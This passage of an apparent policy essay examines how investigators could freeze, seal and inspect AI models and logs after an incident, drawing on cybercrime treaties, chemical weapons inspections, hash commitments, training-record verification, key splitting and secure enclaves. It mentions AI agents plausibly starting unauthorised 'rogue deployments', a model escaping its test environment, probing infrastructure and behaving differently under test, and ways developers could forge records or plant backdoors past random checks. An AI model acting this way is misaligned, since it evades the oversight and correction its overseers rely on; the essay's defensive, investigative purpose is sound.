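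Disclosure is the larger problem, because it usually means handing over a copy. A developer would object strongly to sending its weights to a foreign police force, and A's government would probably object too. The Budapest Convention lets a country disclose data on the condition that the recipient keeps it confidential or uses it only for the stated investigation, but the data could still be stolen.

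C may be able to get around this by asking A's authorities to run the frozen model on C's questions and send back only the answers. Where no other legal assistance treaty applies, Article 27 requires the country that receives a request to follow the procedures the requesting country specifies, unless its own law prevents it. Such a request would be an unusual use of a clause written for ordinary evidence, and C would have to trust A to run the right model.

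### When B pleads national security

B can refuse the freeze if it "considers" that complying would probably harm its security. That wording leaves the judgement to B, and C has no quick way to challenge it. B might have a sound reason, for instance if the same machines process military data. It might also want to protect a profitable data centre business or hide its own part in the incident.

C would still have other options:

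- It could ask A to preserve the developer's own copies of the transcripts and weights. Article 29 covers data located in the country that receives the request, so copies in A would qualify.
- A could use its domestic powers to order the developer to preserve data that it controls in B. If A is the United States, the CLOUD Act of 2018 may also help. Congress passed it after a dispute over whether an American court could demand data that Microsoft held in Ireland.
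- If the developer had the legal authority to disclose the data and agreed to do so, Article 32 would let C receive it directly from B without asking B's government.

None of these would recover records that only the data centre's operator holds, such as its network traffic and job histories. C would need those records to check the developer's account.

A is just as likely to object on security grounds, because governments increasingly treat the best AI models as strategic assets. That objection is much weaker against a freeze than against disclosure, since a frozen file stays in the country and nobody abroad reads it. An AI agreement could therefore allow refusal on security grounds only at the disclosure stage. Governments might still object that a freeze would make them admit that a secret model exists, or keep a dangerous one they would rather destroy. For those cases, the agreement could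 let a government preserve the files without confirming what they are.

### Channels between governments

Governments have begun to set up arrangements specifically for AI incidents. The United States and China announced the most prominent one after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a new bilateral dialogue on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which also promise a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, but neither quoted statement mentions evidence.

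Few details have emerged since about how the channel will work. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* said it was still being developed. It would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, and the governments also planned to share good practice in evaluating and testing advanced models. Nothing published so far includes a duty to preserve evidence.

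The channel could still help. These two countries share no treaty for fast freezes, but a warning on the first day would give the other government time to secure its companies' records under its own law. However, a hotline mainly helps prevent a dangerous misunderstanding in the first few hours, while investigators need the same files months later. The Budapest contact points are useful because a legal duty backs the phone call.

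A modest addition would be a standard message between the United States and China that lists the records to preserve and asks for confirmation within 24 hours that they have been frozen for 90 days. Neither government would have to admit fault or disclose a file. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* for regular contact before an emergency, and the two governments could practise with such messages after minor incidents. China might well suspect that a request to freeze a leading developer's files was an attempt to learn what files existed, and American officials would have the same worry. Describing the records in general terms would reduce that risk.

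In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident, the harm it caused and the system involved. If countries adopt it, an investigator in C could compare the hospital's case with similar reports from elsewhere, which might reveal a fault that one incident would not. The framework is voluntary and does not oblige anyone to preserve the files behind a report. Reports would be more useful to investigators if they also stated who holds the logs and when the logs are due to be deleted.

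National AI institutes also share information. Ten institutes or equivalent government bodies formed an international network in November 2024, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. They exchange methods for testing models and have run joint tests, which could help investigators agree on how to examine a preserved model. The network's founding statement focuses on research, testing, common guidance and helping more countries take part. It creates no duty to preserve evidence, and most members could not order a developer to keep a file.

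## Chemical weapons inspections: access under agreed limits

Countries can use cybercrime treaties to have a model preserved on a foreign company's servers, but examining it usually means receiving a copy. Negotiators of a chemical weapons ban faced a similar problem in the 1980s, because they wanted inspectors to enter factories and military bases whose owners had many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 addresses this through managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate limits that let the inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets.

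The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Most inspections are routine visits to sites that governments have declared, including ordinary chemical plants. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) also describes challenge inspections, which are more intrusive. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse.

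### From the request to the gate

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex sets out the procedure. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes that part as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. In the table, "arrival" means when the team reaches an agreed point of entry, usually an airport.

| Stage | Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop it | The accuser names the site, the suspected breach and the grounds for suspicion; blocking the request takes a three-quarters vote |
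| Notice | At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect |
| Exit log | Within 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Securing the site | Within 36 hours after arrival | The host brings the inspectors to the perimeter, where they watch the exits themselves |
| Access | Within 108 hours after arrival | The host lets the inspectors in on negotiated terms |
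| Inspection | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | The inspectors examine buildings and records, interview staff and take samples |
| Report | Preliminary version within 72 hours of the team's return | The accuser, the host and the Executive Council receive it |

Inspectors can film traffic and search lorries at the exits, but they may not search people or private cars. Experts at a workshop noted that staff could therefore drive away with incriminating documents (Tucker 2002, *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The OPCW also considered the host's own exit log worthless as evidence.

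If inspectors give the shortest notice allowed and exit monitoring starts as late as allowed, the host has 24 hours before anyone must record what leaves the site. That may be tolerable for a chemical plant, because a reactor is hard to move in a day and inspectors can test the soil and waste water around the site. But a company could send a 2-terabyte copy of a model's weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes, and delete the original in less time.

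An AI inspection would therefore have to begin with a freeze on the data centre's storage, no later than the notice. The operator would suspend automatic deletion, take snapshots of the relevant disks, make them read-only, and keep a record of outgoing network traffic. Customers could keep using other machines. The snapshots matter more than the traffic record, which would probably reveal the removal of a whole model but could easily miss a small text file.

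The convention allows faster entry to many declared sites, where the briefing and discussion of the inspection plan may together take no more than three hours. Governments could similarly speed up access for AI inspections by registering large data centres and agreeing beforehand which storage systems a freeze would cover.

The OPCW recently had to rely on a host country to keep evidence in place. OPCW (2026) describes undeclared items at a Syrian military base, some of which might have counted as chemical weapons. Poor security delayed a visit in 2025, so the OPCW advised the Syrian authorities to safeguard the items where they were until inspectors arrived in January 2026. A host that wants the inspection can do this well, but with an unwilling host the OPCW would have needed its own seals or cameras.

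### What the host may hide

Inside the site, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to enter ("random selective access" in the annex). In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, a host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let them look into a room from the doorway. The host may protect national security but may not invoke it to conceal a breach. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access they received and whether it was enough to do their job.

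Britain tested inspections under agreed limits at its own sensitive government sites. A British official told Tucker's workshop that some form of access was possible in every building, however sensitive. Because Britain wanted the procedure to work, these exercises show only that a willing government can admit inspectors and still protect its secrets.

The treaty's list of protective measures would need changes for AI. Chemical inspectors lose little evidence when the host logs off its computers, but in an AI incident the computers hold nearly all the evidence. The host could instead hide other customers' data and unrelated projects, and answer agreed questions rather than let inspectors browse freely. Inspectors might ask which runs contacted the victim's servers, which checkpoint controlled those runs, and whether training had rewarded similar behaviour. The company's staff would run each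 search on the frozen files while the inspectors watched.

If an answer would expose a valuable training method, the company would have to offer an alternative. It might let a single inspector read the relevant code, or repeat part of the training with and without the suspected cause and show the difference. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and did not require OpenAI to offer an alternative.

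Restricted answers can also be hard to trust. The OPCW's portable chemical analysers use "blinding" software with five levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, it reports only whether a sample contains any chemical from the treaty's most dangerous category. According to Tucker, the chemist then cannot see how well the result matches the reference data, or even whether the machine is working. A search tool that returned only yes or no would have the same problem. Inspectors could test it by adding a few transcripts of their own to the collection and checking that the tool finds them.

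Random selection works better with files than with buildings. If a site has 20 buildings and one hides a weapon, inspectors who enter five at random have a 25% chance of finding it. If 1% of a company's transcripts show a forbidden behaviour, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the company must finalise the full list of transcripts before the draw, and a sample can still miss a rare event.

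### Why no country has requested a challenge inspection

*The First Review Conference of the CWC* (Mathews, 2006) reports that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997. No member had used the treaty's separate procedure for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons either. As of early December 2026, there still appears to have been no request.

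One explanation is that members have gentler options. Mathews notes that several resolved their concerns by asking for clarification, and the OPCW has sent special missions to countries including Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. This explains many quiet disputes, but not why the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty without requesting an inspection.

Tucker offers two reasons that fit the Iranian case better: a request could expose intelligence sources, and the accused government could demand an inspection in return. Inspectors might also find nothing. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) thinks members feared the political risk and the damage a failed inspection would do to the procedure. Bertha adds that each year without a request makes the first one more consequential.

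Practical obstacles can also prevent or delay an inspection. In Ukraine, an inspection at the front would need a ceasefire, and the perpetrator would probably try to destroy the evidence first, according to RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*. Even in peacetime, a team could lose time on paperwork because, by May 2025, 51 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their countries.

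The repeated use of chemical weapons in Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013, makes it hard to believe that the threat of inspection deters violations so well that nobody needs to carry it out. When Syria joined, the OPCW's Executive Council gave every member the right to have inspectors sent to any suspected Syrian site, with no vote to block the visit. Nobody used that right either. This suggests to me that members are held back more by the consequences of making an accusation than by any weakness in the rules.

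Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, asks why the United States launched strikes after a chemical attack on Douma in 2018 instead of requesting an inspection. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent for requesting one. Governments may never use a procedure that they reserve for the gravest suspicions. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by making a defined incident trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another.

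The special missions to Syria shared a weakness with METR's investigation. The missions depended on the consent of the government under suspicion, and the members had not negotiated the missions' terms of reference. Trapp argues that this left the missions open to accusations of bias and poor procedure.

### Who holds the samples

The convention sets out how a sample should travel:

1. The host's staff take the sample while the inspectors watch, unless both sides have agreed that the inspectors will take it. The host may keep a portion or a duplicate.
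2. The inspectors seal and label the containers and document every handover.
3. If the sample needs analysis elsewhere, it goes to the OPCW's own laboratory. Staff there split it, give the portions new codes and add control samples, whose contents they know. Some of these are blanks, which contain none of the chemicals in question.
4. At least two outside laboratories analyse the portions.
5. Unused material returns to the OPCW.

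The outside laboratories are "designated", meaning that the OPCW has approved them and they must keep passing its proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Using laboratories in different countries makes it harder for one government to influence the result. The codes and controls also guard against honest error. If a laboratory finds nerve agent in a blank, its other results are doubtful.

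A Confidentiality Annex protects what inspectors learn, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* says it is as binding on members as the treaty's articles. OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The Director-General can discipline staff who leak and, for a serious breach, waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. Its record was good, at least in its early years, because Mathews cites only three minor breaches of procedure in 2002, none of which disclosed any secrets.

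### Ghouta, 2013

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the Ghouta suburbs near Damascus. Syria had not yet joined the convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect. The UN investigated under the Secretary-General's mechanism, which covers alleged chemical and biological attacks. The National Defense University traces such UN inquiries to American allegations about Indochina and Afghanistan in the 1970s. The mechanism draws on a roster of experts and laboratories, and UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists their recent training in managing crime scenes and transporting toxic samples.

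A UN team was already in Damascus to examine earlier allegations. It still needed Syrian consent and temporary ceasefires, and reached the first site five days after the attack. With support from OPCW inspectors, it measured rocket parts, sampled the ground, and took blood, urine and hair from survivors. Syrian officials watched staff in The Hague prepare the samples for the laboratories. The team reported on 16 September that it had clear and convincing evidence of rockets containing sarin.

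The report also described weaknesses in its evidence. The team had little time at each site, and people had handled rocket fragments before it arrived. Some people arrived carrying other suspected munitions. The two laboratories did not always detect the same chemicals in the environmental samples, and the report printed both sets of results. The blood evidence was stronger, because sarin leaves traces in survivors for weeks and the inspectors drew the blood themselves.

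Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the report selective and said the team had ignored Syrian material that implicated rebels. A UN spokesman replied that the findings were indisputable. Ryabkov's complaint concerned who had fired the rockets, which the team had no mandate to decide, and did not account for the sarin in the victims' blood. When a later joint body of the UN and the OPCW blamed Syrian forces for some other attacks, Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate. Because the Ghouta team reported its technical findings without assigning blame, its record of the evidence did not depend on settling the dispute over who was responsible.

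### Salisbury, 2018

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed, and Britain blamed Russia. Britain then asked the OPCW to check the identification independently. OPCW staff collected blood and environmental samples themselves and received portions of the British samples for comparison.

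The OPCW published a summary on 12 April, reporting that designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's finding and that the chemical was of high purity, but not naming the chemical. It gave the name and structure in a classified report to all member governments, including Russia's. Withholding the structure from the public was sensible because publishing it might have helped somebody make the poison. Neither version identified who had made or used the chemical.

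Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted what he said were confidential results from a Swiss laboratory. The results included BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people without usually killing them, and he asked why the OPCW had left it out. The OPCW replied that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample prepared by its own laboratory, and that it had nothing to do with Salisbury. That explanation is convincing, because testing laboratories in this way is standard OPCW practice. But outsiders had to trust the OPCW about which sample was the control. The OPCW could let them check by lodging a hash commitment to its list of controls before sending the samples, then publishing the list if a dispute arose.

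Russia also objected that Britain had refused a joint investigation and was withholding evidence. Britain answered that it would not let a suspect help run the inquiry. Russia had a stronger case on procedure. The treaty gives a government up to ten days to answer another's request for clarification, but Britain had demanded an explanation by the end of the next day. Trapp thinks the demand did not follow the treaty's rules. The demand did not affect the chemical findings, but it gave Russia an objection that Britain could easily have avoided.

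### Splitting an AI report

A similar split would suit an AI investigation. The public version could give the sequence of events, the probable cause and any limits on the inspectors' access. Governments would also receive the details needed to repair systems or repeat the analysis, such as the security flaws an agent had used. For challenge inspections, the Verification Annex adds a further level of secrecy by keeping the most detailed material in an appendix held at the OPCW.

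The annex also lets the host see the draft report and identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW's staff decide whether to remove it. OpenAI, by contrast, could itself redact non-public information from METR's report. An AI agreement should follow the chemical weapons rule, because a company that controlled redactions could remove embarrassing findings by calling them trade secrets.

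### Two laboratories, one sealed model

Two independent laboratories could test the same preserved model without seeing each other's results. It would be safer to bring both teams to one secure facility in the developer's country than to send each a copy. An independent custodian would load the sealed weights and check them against the stored fingerprint to confirm that they had not changed. The custodian could also give both teams a control, a different model whose behaviour the custodian already knew, without telling them which model was which.

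The two teams' results would not match exactly. If a model tries to escape its test environment in 10% of runs and each team runs it 200 times, one team could easily count 15 attempts and the other 25 by chance. The teams would therefore have to agree in advance on the prompts, the surrounding software, the number of runs and how large a difference would matter.

Inspectors may not need to travel for every test. RUSI reports that in March 2018 an OPCW team in The Hague watched by satellite as people in Libya took samples at a former chemical weapons store. Remote viewing would be even easier for a model test, though inspectors could not confirm from a video feed alone which model was running.

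### Where the comparison fails

A small chemical sample reveals little beyond its composition, though its impurities may give clues to the production method. The laboratories use part of the sample and return the rest. A copy of a model's weights, by contrast, gives a laboratory the whole asset, and returning that copy would not prove that the laboratory hadn't kept another.

The OPCW's penalties would be a weak deterrent against stealing something so valuable. OPCW inspectors normally serve for at most seven years, and their secrecy agreements last five years after they leave. Many people qualified to inspect a leading AI company would probably come from its competitors or hope to work for one later. The treaty also bars citizens of the accusing and accused countries from a challenge inspection team. In a dispute between the United States and China, that rule would exclude a large share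 of the world's AI experts.

Methods for testing a model are also less settled than methods for detecting sarin. Trapp argues that a technical finding must bear directly on the legal question, come from accepted methods with known margins of error, and be judged against accepted criteria. Chemists can meet these conditions for a listed nerve agent, but AI researchers have no agreed list of forbidden behaviours, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Inspectors can still establish facts such as which model ran and what it did, which is closer to identifying a chemical than judging why the model acted would be.

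*Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, examines agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons for lessons about AI, including how to balance transparency against security. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three use security features in AI chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. The paper acknowledges that much of the technology still needs to be built or tested.

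Their proposals are mainly for checking whether governments follow ongoing rules on AI development. An incident investigation is narrower because it covers particular runs on particular dates. Inspectors could begin with agreed searches and supervised tests on the developer's premises while engineers develop better ways to examine a model without exposing it.

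## Sealing records and checking them without disclosure

Engineers have built several tools for checking a file without handing it over, although they have tried most of them only on small models. The tools address investigators' fear that the custodian will alter or delete the evidence, and the custodian's fear that investigators will copy it. Both fears appear throughout the earlier cases.

### Hash commitments

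A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes long. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. The developer lodges this string, the file's fingerprint, in a hash commitment, and anyone who later receives the file can recompute it. If a record is very short, an outsider could hash every possible entry until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

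A developer can lodge a single fingerprint for a million log entries. It hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one string is left, called the root. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed such a hash tree for training records. The developer signs the root and later reveals only the records that an inspector asks for. To prove that one entry belongs to a tree of a million, it supplies 20 intermediate hashes, or 640 bytes.

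The best moment to take the fingerprint depends on the evidence:

- For training data and settings, it is before the run starts.
- For checkpoints, it is when the developer saves them.
- For transcripts and logs, it is every few minutes while the agents run.
- For disk images, it is straight after copying, before staff repair the machine.

Lodging a fingerprint, or hash, of a record is easy. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, hashed its research plan and obtained a signed receipt showing the time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a random number 1 hour 54 minutes after the receipt was issued, so the researchers could not have known the number when they fixed the plan. Anyone can check this without their help. After an AI incident, investigators could use a random number published after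 the records were fingerprinted to choose which ones to examine, and the developer could not have prepared for the choice.

Such a check only works if the developer commits to its training data and model before seeing the test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several schemes for certifying models without revealing them. Most either did not specify when the developer learns the test data or assumed that the developer's training data or model was trustworthy. A developer that sees the test data first can forge training data to pass the test.

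Sealing a false record does not make it true, whether the record is a transcript that an agent falsified or a training log. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) notes that an intact chain of hashes does not establish that the claimed training produced the log.

One remedy is to have a device outside the developer's control make the record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The developer would later have to show that its declared work matched the traffic. This could expose an undeclared connection to a victim's server. However, the design is only an outline, and the gateway would not record traffic between machines inside the data centre.

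Another check is to rerun the model on a random sample of logged inputs, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests. If the sealed model would almost never have produced a logged command, the entry is suspect. A rerun cannot test the replies an agent received from other machines, so those need a separate log.

### Checking how a developer trained a model

Investigators may also need to know whether a developer trained a model in the way it claims. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for catching large training runs that break an agreed rule. (Chinchilla is a language model.) It would work as follows:

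1. Firmware on each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It hashes the copy and stores the hash where the developer cannot change it.
2. The developer keeps the training records, including the data in order, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each hash they find, the developer must produce training records that lead to those weights.
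4. Both sides load the records into a computing cluster that they trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster retrains a few segments between neighbouring checkpoints and reports only whether the results match.

Shavit estimated that inspectors who checked about 770 chips a year at a company with 100,000 Nvidia H100s would have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Shavit also estimated that covering ten million chips worldwide, each faster than an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year. That would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

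The system is meant for routine monitoring, but after an incident the stored hashes could also show whether a developer had kept training a model past the stated end date. As of 2023, firmware could not easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Nobody had a proven way to detect forged training records from a developer willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run, either.

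*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses the forgery problem by requiring the developer to derive a model's random starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one data point then changes the entire order, which makes it very hard to work backwards from a finished model to a false dataset. The paper also reports that a language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on, so inspectors can test whether a checkpoint was recently trained on particular data without retraining anything.

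Their main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The new tests would add about 1.3% to the cost of training. The tests exposed a record that joined two separate runs together, and one that filled a gap with invented checkpoints. But the memory test cannot find undeclared data, because the inspectors do not know what to look for. Retraining a segment reveals such data if the inspectors pick the right segment.

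The method also has two major limitations for investigating incidents. Inspectors see the data, code and weights, and the method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates that data during training and nobody can commit to it beforehand. It therefore could not be used to check whether training had rewarded OpenAI's research model for probing infrastructure.

Later work has confirmed some of these weaknesses and reduced others. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) found in tests that the 2023 method could not reliably detect added data. Their own system fingerprints the model at every update and replays about 1% of the updates during training. It caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison a model. Training took up to 19% longer with the system, on models of up to 2 billion parameters.

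That is a large advance on GPT-2, though about 500 times smaller than a trillion-parameter model. The practical version also relies on a disguised program that runs on the developer's machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for an academic leaderboard, but a government protecting a leading company would have the staff and the motive to break the program.

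Rerunning the declared code isn't enough either; somebody also has to inspect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a developer could submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values prepared earlier, and the rerun would match perfectly. It also notes that researchers have run few experiments on these methods, and suggests that the methods might extend to reinforcement learning with extra checks on how the model generates its data.

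*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates logging weights on chips as moderately feasible within one to five years. Retraining in a jointly trusted data centre needs no new chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. For a single incident involving a known developer and model, retraining a few segments seems the more realistic option.

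### How many segments to check

Retraining every segment would take as much computation as the original run, so inspectors check a random sample. If a fraction f of the segments is false, inspectors who draw k segments will miss all the false ones with probability (1 − f)^k and catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, the formula gives the 95% confidence mentioned earlier for a sample of transcripts. If 10% of the segments are false, 29 checks give the same confidence, but if 0.1% are false, reaching it takes nearly 3,000. The formula does not include the total number of segments, so a long run needs no more checks than a short one with the same share of false segments.

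*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on very small models, with at most about 500,000 parameters. The simulated cheat trained for only part of the run and invented the rest of the record. The inspectors retrained ten segments.

| Share of the run that was false | Cheats that should escape, at most | Cheats that did escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
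| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The formula was fairly accurate. In the worst group, 22 of 45 cheats went undetected, and in 21 of those cases the ten draws included no false segment. The remaining case is more troubling because the inspectors drew a partly false segment and it passed.

It passed because inspectors have to allow some tolerance. Even honest reruns do not match exactly, because small differences in how chips carry out arithmetic accumulate. For the image classifier in these tests, the tolerance ranged from 5% to 84% of the distance the weights moved during the segment, so at the upper end a segment could be mostly wrong and still pass.

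The 95% figure thus depends on several assumptions:

- *The check recognises every false segment.* If it recognises only half of them, 300 checks give a 78% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 600.
- *The developer seals the whole record before the draw.* Nguyen and colleagues warn that if inspectors announce their draws as training proceeds, the developer learns when the checks are over and can safely invent the rest.
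- *The developer cannot predict or influence the draw.* A public random number published after sealing would satisfy this.
- *The cheating covers a meaningful share of the run.* If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding it.
- *Honest segments pass.* If one in 1,000 fails by accident, 300 checks will raise at least one false alarm about 26% of the time, so a failure should lead to a closer look rather than an accusation.

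The assumption that tampering would affect a meaningful share of the training is the hardest to defend. Planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, may require tampering with very little of it. Liu and Sharma's system has the same limitation. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, 300 false updates have only a 5% chance of all escaping replay, but a single one has a 99% chance. Random checks are therefore good evidence that a developer has not invented much of its record, but they can easily miss a small, deliberate change.

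Computing time also limits the sample. If a developer saves a checkpoint every hour of a 90-day run, retraining 300 of the segments between checkpoints would occupy a cluster equivalent to the original for twelve and a half days. With weekly checkpoints, retraining even one segment would take that cluster a week.

Nguyen and colleagues reduce storage by having the developer fingerprint every checkpoint, keep only those that the draw selects and delete the rest. That suits a routine audit, but after an incident investigators may want a checkpoint that the draw didn't select, so a preservation duty should still require developers to keep the weekly checkpoints.

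### Who should hold the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing weights and datasets, but they list custody across organisations as an unsolved problem. Under every option, somebody could misuse or lose the evidence. In the table, "under seal" means the developer keeps the files while an outsider holds their hashes.

| Custodian | Who could read the files or run the model | What a thief would need | Who could destroy the evidence |
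|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under seal | The developer's staff | To break into the developer; no new copy exists | The developer, though the fingerprints would expose any substitution |
| Cloud provider | The provider, if it has the key | To break into a large company with strong security | The provider, or the developer if it controls the account |
| National institute | The institute, and perhaps its government's intelligence agencies | To break into a government body | The government, if the evidence embarrasses it |
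| Neutral third party | Its staff | To break into what may be a small organisation | Its staff, or authorities in the country where it operates |
| Encrypted copies with a split key | Any three of five key holders acting together | An encrypted copy and three parts of the key | Anyone who can delete every copy, or three holders who withhold or lose their parts |

Leaving the records with the developer avoids an extra copy, but if the developer deletes a file, its fingerprint cannot restore it. A cloud provider already has suitable storage and security, though some providers also develop AI models and would be holding a competitor's secrets. A national institute may have trained staff, but a foreign government is unlikely to trust one that answers to the developer's home government. Governments would accept a neutral body more easily, but it would probably be less able to defend itself against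 a foreign intelligence service.

An outsider can hold redacted transcripts and logs. For weights, the case for encryption with a split key is strongest, because the custodian can then store a copy without being able to run it.

### Splitting a key among five holders

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A computer chooses two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and works out 7 + 3x + 2x² for x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each holder receives one of the results, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.

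Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of those points, so any three holders can work out where it starts. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders can't do this, because every possible key has a curve that fits their two points. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so that two holders learn nothing about the key.

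The five could be the developer, its government, the government of an affected country, an international organisation and a university in a neutral country. The developer alone could not block an examination, and no single government could open the file. If each holder has a 5% chance of having its part stolen over some period, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves obtain three parts is about 0.1%. The same calculation applies to accidental loss. Assuming independence is optimistic, however, because one intelligence service might target all five holders, and a flaw in software they all use would expose them together.

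Splitting a key also leaves several practical problems:

- Three holders can open the file secretly. If the developer's government can put pressure on the developer and one more holder, it effectively controls three parts.
- The key protects against reading, not deletion, so the encrypted file needs to exist in several places. On the storage prices used earlier, five copies of a trillion-parameter model would cost about $250 a month.
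- A developer could encrypt the wrong model. Before sealing, the other holders should watch the model answer some logged requests and compare its answers with the log.
- Whoever reassembles the key can copy it, and then copy the model. The holders should therefore combine their parts only inside a machine that none of them controls alone.

### Examining a model without taking a copy

Investigators already do supervised work on developers' systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using that access, METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission.

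*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR researchers the kind of access its employees have. Such access should let investigators check things for themselves, which METR could not do at OpenAI. But they also learn a great deal unrelated to the question, and the developer can see everything they do.

A secure enclave could limit both problems. It is a protected area of a computer whose processor encrypts the memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The developer and the investigators each check this signature before sending anything in. The developer then uploads the model, and the investigators upload their questions. The enclave runs only code that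 both have approved and returns only the results they agreed on.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which Google did not have to hand over the weights. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used secret prompts that no model had seen before, covering weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private prompts. The test worked, though the paper gives no scores for the model.

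This was considerable progress from a 2024 trial with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, which used only GPT-2 and five rows of test data. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now slow such tests more than the computing does.

The Gemini trial still required AVERI to trust Google on several points. Google could not use openly available parts to rewrite all the software that runs the model, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Google's cloud hosted the enclave, and Google's services signed and verified the report on what software was running. This reliance on Google may be acceptable when both sides want the test to succeed, but if Google were under investigation, it would still own the model, the building and part of the verification system.

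Model size is another obstacle. The trial used one H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work.

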